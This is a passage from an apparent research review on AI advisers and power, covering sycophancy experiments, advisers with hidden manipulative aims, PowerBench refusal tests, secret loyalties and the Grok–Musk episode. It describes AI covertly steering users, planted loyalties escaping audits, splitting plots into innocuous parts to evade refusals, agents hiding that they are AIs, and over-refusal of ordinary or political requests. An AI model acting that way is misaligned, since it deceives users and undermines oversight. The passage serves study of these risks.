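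Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reached a much more negative conclusion about AI's effect on people in personal quarrels. They first gave 11 models 2,000 online forum posts whose writers had been judged by other members to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. In one experiment, 804 people read an AI's response to a quarrel of this kind and imagined themselves as the person who had asked. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. In both experiments, each person got either a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side.

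Participants with the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 and 10 per cent. The effects were smaller in the second experiment, which used real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment before *Science* published the work in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither giving the AI a neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed the effect.

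The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, and had no group without AI. Their result agrees with the finding that extra sycophancy pushes people towards their existing views, but it doesn't show whether people who discuss a quarrel with an ordinary AI end up more stubborn than people who discuss it with nobody.

The kind of decision probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI received a full description of each task, so it could point out what the user had missed. An AI asked about a quarrel gets only one side, from someone with an interest in how the story sounds. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. If a minister asks how a bond auction works, an AI can similarly fill in what the minister has missed. But if the minister asks whether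 the central bank's governor has behaved unreasonably, the AI has only the minister's account to go on, and an agreeable AI can add little besides agreement.

The papers also differ on what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic AI's responses 9 per cent higher for quality and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to make AI that flatters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. These findings could both be right, because Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, while Conlon and Schwardmann's was much more sycophantic than those models. People may like roughly the amount of flattery they now get. If so, the market won't increase it much, but won't remove it either.

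### Advice that people liked and did not follow

People can think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

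Participants rated the AI as far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the person meant to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a real drop of a few pounds, so it is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect.

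The AI's recommendations may explain the result. When the researchers asked the model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It had apparently adapted to the person it was talking to. Testing a model alone can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it will give a particular user. A ministry that vetted an AI adviser only with standard questions might approve it based on answers quite different from the advice the minister later gets.

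People who found their adviser more agreeable also thought it was less manipulative, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Agreeableness is a poor guide to manipulation if someone has built the adviser to deceive, because such an adviser can easily agree with the user.

### Advisers with hidden aims

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice on an everyday topic from an AI with a hidden, harmful aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the AI nudged them towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants had an interface that flagged manipulative passages after the third reply and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve.

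Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The 15.3-point figure probably overstates how far such an adviser could shift a typical belief, because the researchers used topics that had produced large shifts before and steered people towards those they felt least sure about. No group talked to an honest adviser, so some of the movement may have come from discussing the topic at all. The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to get the warnings or not.

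Even with warnings on the screen, participants did not resist the AI in 40.5 per cent of their messages. They questioned its motives in fewer than one message in twenty and argued with its claims far more often. Both groups became more confident in their opinions by about the same amount.

The warnings were based on the AI's own plan, which recorded the tactic and the aim behind each reply. A real user, such as a minister whose AI adviser secretly served a data-centre company, could not expect to see that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

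Better detection of manipulative language might not solve this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with advisers of this kind. Models could learn to recognise manipulative tactics, but the tactics in a conversation did not correlate with how much the person's belief changed. If that holds generally, a monitor that counts flattery and scare stories could miss the most damaging conversations. For example, a calm, well-argued recommendation that leaves out one important fact might sway a minister more than flattery would.

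*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that did not depend on access to the adviser's plan. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that covertly used tactics such as flattery and favouritism towards particular brands. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative message. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Warnings from a separate AI at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent. Warning people beforehand did not clearly help, and making them write a response to each warning added no clear benefit.

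These results need repeating, because each of the five groups had only about 30 people. Everyone also received steered advice, so the experiment can't show how many people would have made the same choices anyway. Still, people who were warned at the right moment followed less of the advice, though they were no better at spotting manipulation. In an earlier shopping experiment described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who correctly worked out that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Recognising manipulation and resisting it seem to be separate skills, so training officials to spot manipulative AI may protect them less than one would hope.

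### Advisers that are often wrong

A person might still find out that an adviser is unreliable by seeing how its advice turns out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for one answer. The adviser was usually an AI that the researchers had told to be as persuasive as possible, and for some participants it argued for the wrong answer every time.

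People who learned the correct answer after each conversation took the adviser's record into account. They followed an adviser with a good record 67 per cent of the time and one with a bad record 21 per cent. Among people who never learned the answers, the adviser that was always wrong was persuasive 48 per cent of the time and the one that was right 38 per cent, which was not a meaningful difference.

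Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had little confidence. Even after participants had been told four times in a row that the AI was wrong, it still persuaded them in 61 per cent of cases. Average confidence in their answer rose from 21 to 76 per cent across all participants, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

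One result bears directly on secret loyalties. Some participants had an AI that answered four questions correctly and then argued for a false answer to the fifth. It persuaded them in 96 per cent of cases, though the exact figure means little because there were only 24 such participants and they were already unsure of the answer. An adviser that misled a minister only about data centres would be using the same method, and it would work because the adviser had been reliable on everything else.

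In one experiment, participants could tell roughly how often an AI adviser was wrong, but not why. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent, and a good track record made the AI advisers more persuasive by a larger margin than it did the human advisers.

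Jones and colleagues note that quick feedback of this kind may be rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask for advice about things they don't know. The results of a financial or career decision may arrive years later and depend on much besides the advice, and some political questions are never settled. Feedback also seemed to help in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, but a finance minister rarely gets feedback that clear.

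### From a short chat to months in office

Nearly all these participants were students or paid volunteers who spent a few minutes with an AI they had no reason to care about. Officials and executives have far more at stake, know their subjects better and may use the same system for years. Some of the findings are more likely than others to apply to them.

The results on cheating have the strongest case for applying outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who lie about die rolls are also more likely to dodge fares and use deceptive sales practices, and the tax game has predicted how real taxpayers behave. However, neither task involved any serious risk of punishment. A minister who cheats could go to prison, and an AI may keep a fuller record of its instructions than a human assistant would. Fear of discovery should discourage explicit orders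 to cheat, but it gives the minister even more reason to be vague, because a log that contains only a respectable goal is a good defence.

Experience with AI might make people more careful or more dependent. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI moved weekly users away from their initial leanings more than it moved other people. They reasonably take this as a sign that weekly users aren't especially vulnerable to flattery, but it could also mean that these users take more notice of what an AI says. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and people who choose to use AI every week may have differed from others before they started.

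The biggest unknown is how the effect builds up over repeated conversations. The experiments on hidden aims measured beliefs as soon as the conversation ended, so they can't show whether the effect would last a week. As an invented example, if each weekly conversation moves a minister's opinion by 2 points and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next one, the total shift levels off at 4 points. If only a tenth fades each week, it levels off at 20. An effect too small for these experiments to detect could therefore matter a great deal over a year, or not at all, depending on how quickly it fades.

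Participants in these experiments made their decisions alone, whereas a minister works among civil servants, journalists and opposition politicians who have reasons to point out bad decisions. Their criticism supplies some of the feedback the participants lacked, but it offers less protection if the minister stops listening or if the critics consult the same model. The experiments may therefore overstate the risk to a minister in a well-run department and be more accurate for a chief executive whom nobody contradicts.

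A better experiment would randomly assign different AI advisers to departments for several months, then compare the departments' decisions and how well officials could explain them. An employer could run this with honest advisers to see whether officials' views drift towards those of the model they use. Running it with an adviser secretly designed to serve someone else's interests would be unethical, so the best controlled evidence on such advisers may remain short experiments on volunteers who are told the truth at the end.

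## Tests of whom AI models will help and whom they serve

Testing whether an AI model would help someone take power is simpler than testing whether it would sway a minister over several months. Researchers can send the model thousands of requests, change one detail at a time and count the refusals, and they don't have to deceive any volunteers. *PowerBench* (October 2026) tested 24 models this way, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Counting refusals is much less useful for detecting whether a model secretly works for someone other than its user.

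### Asking for power

*PowerBench* covers three kinds of request. In self-empowerment, the user gains power without taking it from anybody. In disempowerment, the user wants somebody else to lose power but gains none. In a "power grab", the paper's term for the third kind, the user can gain power only if somebody else loses it. The means can be legitimate, so this category includes ordinary ambition as well as plots.

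In one such request, a senior partner in an architecture practice wants a colleague's job as managing partner. In another, the head of a national records commission wants sole authority to settle disputed facts, a power that currently belongs to a citizens' assembly. The users never say why they want the power or how they might get it. There are 192 requests of each kind, in settings from government to private life. The researchers added 192 control requests, such as one for help exceeding a prescribed dose of medicine, that shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

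Another AI model judged the answers, counting one as a refusal if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal. A lecture followed by a workable plan counted as help, while a suggestion to pursue some other goal counted as a refusal. The judge agreed with the majority of human labellers on 88 per cent of the 60 answers that people also labelled. A second AI judge graded the answers of five of the models and counted 12 per cent as refusals, against the first judge's 16 per cent. The exact rates depend on the judge, but the two nearly always agreed on which version of a request was refused more often.

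On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to remove someone else's power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone. The order was the same for all 24 models. The refusal rate for requests to take power also rose with the number of people who would lose it, from 13.8 per cent for an individual to 41.3 per cent for a whole society. It did not rise this way for the control requests, so the models were not just reacting to any mention of a large population.

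A model that objected only to the user's gain or to the other party's loss should refuse requests that combine the two at most 17.6 per cent of the time, the sum of the two separate refusal rates. The actual rate was 6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.0. The researchers suggest that models may object to people entrenching their power. This is only a hypothesis, because the three kinds of request use different stories, which may explain some of the difference.

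A refusal rate of 41.3 per cent would be weak protection against the hypothetical plot in which copies of one model replace 95 of 100 helpers. It would lower the plot's chance of success from 77 to about 45 per cent, whereas the 95 people, deciding independently, would have lowered it to 0.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because a model might refuse to help with an actual coup far more often than it refuses these mild requests.

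Plotters could also choose their model. Grok 4.3 refused 53.1 per cent of requests for help taking power, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 2.6 per cent. Eighteen of the 24 models refused to help the head of the records commission, and the other six helped. Someone who tried three of the 24 at random would have had about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one that helped.

A model can refuse many requests without being good at recognising dangerous ones. Grok 4.3 also refused 35.4 per cent of the control requests, and models that refused more of one kind of request tended to refuse more of every kind. GPT-5.6 Sol refused control requests more often than requests to take power. The rise in refusals from individuals to societies is better evidence that models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones than any single refusal rate, because it appeared only where somebody stood to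 lose power.

### The same request from a person and from an AI agent

The researchers also tested whether models are warier of AI agents than of people. They rewrote the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent. They left out the requests about health, which would not apply to an agent. In the architecture example, the user became an agent that already ran the practice's core systems and wanted the managing partner's job for itself.

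| Share of requests refused | From a person | From an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Remove someone else's power | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Take power, all cases | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Take power from an individual | 11.9% | 22.3% |
| Take power from a society | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| Control requests | 20.3% | 23.3% |

Ten of the 24 models refused to help the AI agent become managing partner, but only one refused to help the person. Grok 4.3 told the agent that it would not assist with "internal power plays", then wrote the person a speech to deliver to the partners.

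Models also refused more of the agents' control requests, which didn't involve taking power, so part of this gap must have another cause. The models may have reacted to how odd it is for a user to be an AI agent with personal wishes. But the odds of refusal rose by 43 per cent for control requests and by 113 per cent for requests to take power. Oddness alone can't explain that difference unless an agent that wants power seems odder than an agent with other wishes.

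Some extra caution towards agents is sensible. People compete for their colleagues' jobs all the time, but an AI that runs a firm's systems and wants to run the firm would alarm anyone who worries about misalignment. This justification is weaker when a whole society could lose power, because a person can also do enormous harm there. The gap between help for people and help for agents narrowed in those cases, because models became much more cautious about people too. They still helped people with 61 per cent of such requests and AI agents with 55 per cent.

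The agents in this test all wanted power for themselves. An agent that works for a finance minister would make requests on the minister's behalf, and *PowerBench* doesn't show whether other models would treat it like an agent seeking power for itself or like the minister. This matters for human-AI teams in which one AI hands work to others. Adding a version of each request from an agent acting for a named person would help answer the question.

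The extra caution also applies only to agents that say they are AIs. In the original requests, users didn't say they were human, and the researchers reasonably assumed that models would take them for people. An agent could therefore get the same treatment by not mentioning that it is an AI. The researchers note that this result could give agents an incentive to pose as humans.

### Whose power the refusals protect

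When the researchers added nationalities to the requests, models refused less often if Americans would lose power than if American users would take it from others. They refused users from China more often than users from the United States, even on control requests. American and Chinese models had the same biases, but these were small, with average refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 points in comparisons between the American and Chinese sides. Individual models also refused more in some languages than in others, but the languages varied by model, so the effects largely cancelled out.

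Whether the user was a newcomer, an established figure or already dominant had no clear effect on how the models handled any one kind of request, and only a modest effect when the three kinds of request were combined. Anyone worried about concentrated power might want a larger difference, with models most cautious toward people who already have a lot of it.

Refusals can even protect the powerful. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, asked models to produce political criticism such as flyers and poems. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34 per cent of requests about restrictive ones. The people who most need help criticising their government may therefore be the least likely to get it.

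A dissident who wants help writing a leaflet and an official who wants help silencing the dissident are both asking a model to help shift power. If models became more cautious about all such requests, the official would probably lose less, since a state has staff and may have its own models. *PowerBench* can't show how well models tell such users apart, because it doesn't vary whether the people who would lose power hold it legitimately. A higher refusal rate on it would therefore not necessarily be an improvement.

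### What a single request can't reveal

*PowerBench* sent each request once, so it measured a model's first answer rather than what a persistent user could obtain. It also switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models do before answering. When the researchers switched reasoning on for eight of the models, refusals fell. At the higher of the two reasoning settings, the odds of refusal were about a fifth of those without reasoning. Grok 4.3's refusal rate for requests to take power fell by 41 percentage points, while the rates of three other models changed by at most one point.

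Many models in ordinary use reason by default, so the main results probably overstate how often people encounter refusals. The test also left out the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which could refuse either more or less often.

None of the requests specified a means of taking power. This makes comparisons cleaner, because a refusal can't be a response to the user's method, but it doesn't show how models respond to a request that involves blackmail or fraud. Refusal is also a poor measure of harm. If one model advised the head of the records commission to argue openly for the reform and another explained how to discredit the citizens' assembly, both would count as having helped. The researchers discarded the judge's assessments of harmfulness because it marked none of the 60 shared answers as harmful, while most of the human labellers thought six were.

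Each *PowerBench* request makes clear who has power and who wants it. A user could also split a plan into innocuous parts that leave this out, and ask only for routine work such as a summary of a law, a schedule or a letter. Suppose that the model would refuse the whole plan 41.3 per cent of the time, but each of ten parts only 3.1 per cent of the time, the rate for requests to gain power without taking it. If the refusals are independent, the chance that it refuses at least one part is 27 per cent. If it refuses one, the user still has the other nine and can do the missing one by hand or ask another model.

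A separate test suggests that models can miss the purpose of routine work even when it is obvious. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on methods that authoritarian governments have used. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. But when Hall asked for small changes to software, all five complied almost every time, although the surrounding code clearly served an authoritarian purpose. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave a company's critics worse answers.

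Training might correct this, since the models had the evidence. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the scenarios, so Hall wants to keep future ones secret. Hall also thinks the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to bypass a model's guardrails.

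Training can't help if each part of a plan really is innocuous and the model never sees the rest. Dividing up the work can also hide a plan from people. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But officials in the same ministry talk to each other and read the news, so they may eventually work out what they are contributing to. A model that handles each part in a separate conversation can't piece the plan together this way. Whoever runs the model could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but this is little protection if the plotters run the model themselves.

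### Loyalties that nobody declares

A model can also appear to help its user while serving someone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a secret loyalty only if someone planted it intentionally and did not tell the model's operators, auditors or users. The paper's term for the actor who benefits is "principal", but "beneficiary" is less confusing here because the rightful principal of a finance minister's AI adviser is the minister.

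*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes two ways these loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of situations that trigger the loyalty. A narrow loyalty needs a particular cue, while the broadest would have the model look for opportunities in every interaction. The breadth of the action space is how much choice the model has about what to do, from always taking one fixed action to using its own judgement about what would best serve the beneficiary.

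An adviser that secretly served a data-centre company could behave in any of these ways:

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the data-centre tax comes up | Always recommends abolishing the tax | Finds the argument most likely to persuade this minister |
| In every conversation | Praises the company wherever it can | Looks for ways to help the company, including through energy and planning policy |

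Kwon and colleagues report that outside testers have failed to detect loyalties planted in test models. It is still unclear whether anyone can build the broadest kind of loyalty with current methods.

Random checks are unlikely to reveal a narrow loyalty. If the data-centre tax comes up in one conversation in 10,000, testers who examine 1,000 random conversations have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A broad loyalty would appear more often, but each instance might look like ordinary bad advice.

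Testers can improve their chances of finding a secret loyalty by guessing whom it might serve. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly plant one. Testers could work through a list of them and compare the model's answers to matched questions, much as *PowerBench* compares requests that differ only in who is asking. They would have good reason to investigate an AI adviser that recommended abolishing a tax when this helped its maker, but keeping the same tax when abolition would help a rival.

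A model's loyalty can also be open. If a company publishes instructions that tell its model to favour the company, customers can choose another model and the public can object. Kwon and colleagues think these pressures, along with regulation, could deal with open loyalties, whereas secret ones are designed to avoid them. This may be too optimistic about a head of state, who doesn't need customers or anyone's approval to use openly loyal AI in ways that raise the risk of a coup.

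A secretly loyal model also differs from an accidentally misaligned one because someone chose to plant the loyalty. The threat of punishment may deter people from doing this, as it may deter a corrupt minister. The risk of handing power to an AI that turns out to serve nobody may also deter them, although the LessWrong essay suggests that many would accept even a high risk of this for a chance at a loyal superintelligence.

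If the loyalty works as intended, the beneficiary is the model's ally and may already have money, legal authority and other loyal AI systems. But loyalty also limits what the model would do, because the model has a reason to avoid anything the beneficiary would condemn.

### Grok and Elon Musk

The LessWrong essay points out that a model could also become loyal to someone by accident. It suggests something like this may have happened with Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that the model looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions.

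When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch found the same behaviour on several other controversial subjects. The news agency AFP also confirmed it by asking Grok whether people should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

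The software developer Simon Willison tested Grok and got it to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives it before each conversation. The prompt didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Yet when Willison asked about the conflict in the Middle East, Grok's visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Willison guessed that Grok had connected itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, who owns it.

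By 13 July, xAI had changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new version told Grok not to base its preferences on public statements by its developers, especially Musk's. The prompt also stated that the earlier behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way.

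xAI gave a fuller explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 15 July. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company".

This explanation is plausible. It matches Willison's earlier guess, and a company that wanted to plant a secret loyalty would be unlikely to leave the evidence where any user could read it. But it is the company's own account, and xAI had released the model without a system card, the technical description that AI companies usually publish. If the account is correct, Grok did not have a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, which requires intent. They use the case to illustrate how an undisclosed loyalty, intended or not, might look in a model that the public uses.

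The reports are also clearer about where Grok looked for opinions than about what it concluded. A model could read Musk's posts and then disagree with them. Howard's count comes from a single answer. The choice of sources alone would still matter to a minister who relied on such an adviser, because it could leave out arguments the minister needed to hear.

The LessWrong essay offers a different explanation, that Grok's training may have rewarded answers that happened to suit Musk. If so, a new system prompt might suppress the behaviour without removing the tendency. The essay considers accidental loyalties less dangerous than deliberate ones, because the beneficiary isn't already plotting to use them and may be willing to report them. But if such accidents turn out to be common, an executive who deliberately made his company's model favour him could more plausibly call it a quirk of training,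 and investigators would need more than the model's answers to prove otherwise.

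## Usage data on people who hand decisions to AI

Records of ordinary use can show how often people hand their judgement to an AI outside the situations that researchers invent for experiments and model tests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much work people delegate.

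### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a given situation if their beliefs about the world are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their real values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or the person might know the facts and what they value, but the public comment they ask an AI to write might not express their view.

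A transcript rarely shows what somebody really values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They did this without reading the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on each measure and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study common patterns.

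| Distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 245 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 210 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 113 |

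The paper gives an exact rate of severe cases only for beliefs, 0.076 per cent, and places the other two rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The more precise figures come from Anthropic's summary of the research and fall within that range.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback. Opus matched the person's rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. In a separate check, the first model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

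These checks support the general pattern better than the exact rates, because even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. Opus gave about 1,140 conversations a severe rating for beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 150 of the conversations it read, about 735 of these ratings would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

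Handing over actions has the lowest severe rate but the highest moderate rate. A severe rating requires someone to delegate decisions across much of their life, which is seldom visible in a single conversation. A moderate rating covers people who regularly delegate significant but isolated decisions. A minister who relied too heavily on an AI adviser would probably fit the moderate rating better, so the moderate rate of 1 in 113 may be more relevant to government than the severe rate of 1 in 6,000.

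Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude.ai would have about 76,000 of them a day. They would involve fewer than 76,000 people, because someone with a growing delusion may start several conversations a day. Other chatbots have different models and users, so their rates could be higher or lower.

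### From potential to harm

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. That is about one in ten of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, and one in fifty of those with at least moderate potential to distort actions. They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

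Some people adopted conspiracy theories that the AI endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these figures probably understate the harm, since people who follow bad advice may never realise it was bad or return to say so. But the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the ratings against, so false positives could also have raised the figures.

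In most of the troubling conversations, the user asked the AI to take over. Users asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. A person can lose control this way, by repeatedly giving it to an AI that only does as they ask. This doesn't quite fit the usual picture of principal capture, in which an AI steers someone or covertly serves somebody else. Training an AI not to manipulate people would not prevent this loss of control. The AI would also sometimes need to return a decision to the user, who may find that annoying.

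### When it happens, and whether people mind

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential most often, at about 8 per cent according to the paper's text and 9.5 per cent according to a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5 or 6 per cent each for health and society, about 3 per cent for law and government, 1.2 per cent for business and finance, and close to zero for software development, the most common topic.

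Four "amplifying factors" tended to accompany higher rates. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300, severe emotional attachment to the AI in one in 1,200, severe dependence on it in one in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in one in 3,900. The study can't establish that these factors cause people to surrender their judgement, because a crisis may lead people both to seek more advice and to describe themselves as vulnerable.

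Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings can therefore help a company find advice that users regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

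Sharma and colleagues tested whether training also favours such conversations. They used a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an AI into taking over from the user. Choosing the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often answers were disempowering. Ordinary training may therefore not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

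Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. The data can't separate these explanations, and the models have since changed again.

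### How much work people hand over

ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9 per cent of messages in a 2025 study concerned relationships or personal reflection. In nearly half, people sought information to help them make decisions, and in 40 per cent they asked ChatGPT to produce something or complete a task. People ask for finished work more than twice as often on the job as elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers accounts that individuals generally manage themselves.

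Claude.ai conversations show no steady move towards delegation. Anthropic's January 2026 report on Claude's economic uses found that the share in which people hand over a whole task, with little further discussion, rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Under a broader definition of delegation that also includes simple follow-up corrections, the November share was 45 per cent, against 52 per cent for conversations in which people work on the task with Claude. This collaborative share reached 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land.

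Anthropic's June 2026 report compared ordinary Claude conversations with sessions in Claude Code, an agent built for delegation and designed mainly for programming. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. When the same model did the work in both, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, which supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is partly a design choice.

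People are also delegating longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. An AI estimated these times from the requests, so the figures reflect what people tried to delegate, not whether Codex did it well.

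Experience seems to make people delegate less in Claude.ai but more in Claude Code. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had used Claude.ai for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work for longer without approving each step. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for those with around 750 sessions.

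These experienced users may not have given up control, because they also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. But people can only supervise this way if they notice when something is wrong. Anthropic made a mode with automatic approval the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, though not for Enterprise customers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Many people will therefore delegate approval without having decided to.

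Mistakes also become harder to notice as agents produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so what they see of the work increasingly depends on what those tools select.

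Delegating a task to an AI is different from letting it make one's decisions, however. Someone who asks an AI to translate a treaty hands over the whole task but may give up no important decision. A conversation in which someone spends 50 messages asking whether to dismiss a colleague, then follows the AI's advice, might count as collaboration rather than delegation. The conversations that most worried Sharma and colleagues often ran to dozens of exchanges. A government that tracked only how often its officials delegated whole tasks could miss those who were letting AI decide for them.

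### The missing ministers and generals

None of these sources has figures for ministers or generals. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of speeches suggesting that some British members of parliament use AI to help write them, but the analysis doesn't show whether this changes what the members believe or how they vote. Their 3 per cent rate for law and government is for a topic, so it would include a tenant asking about an eviction as well as an official asking about a new law.

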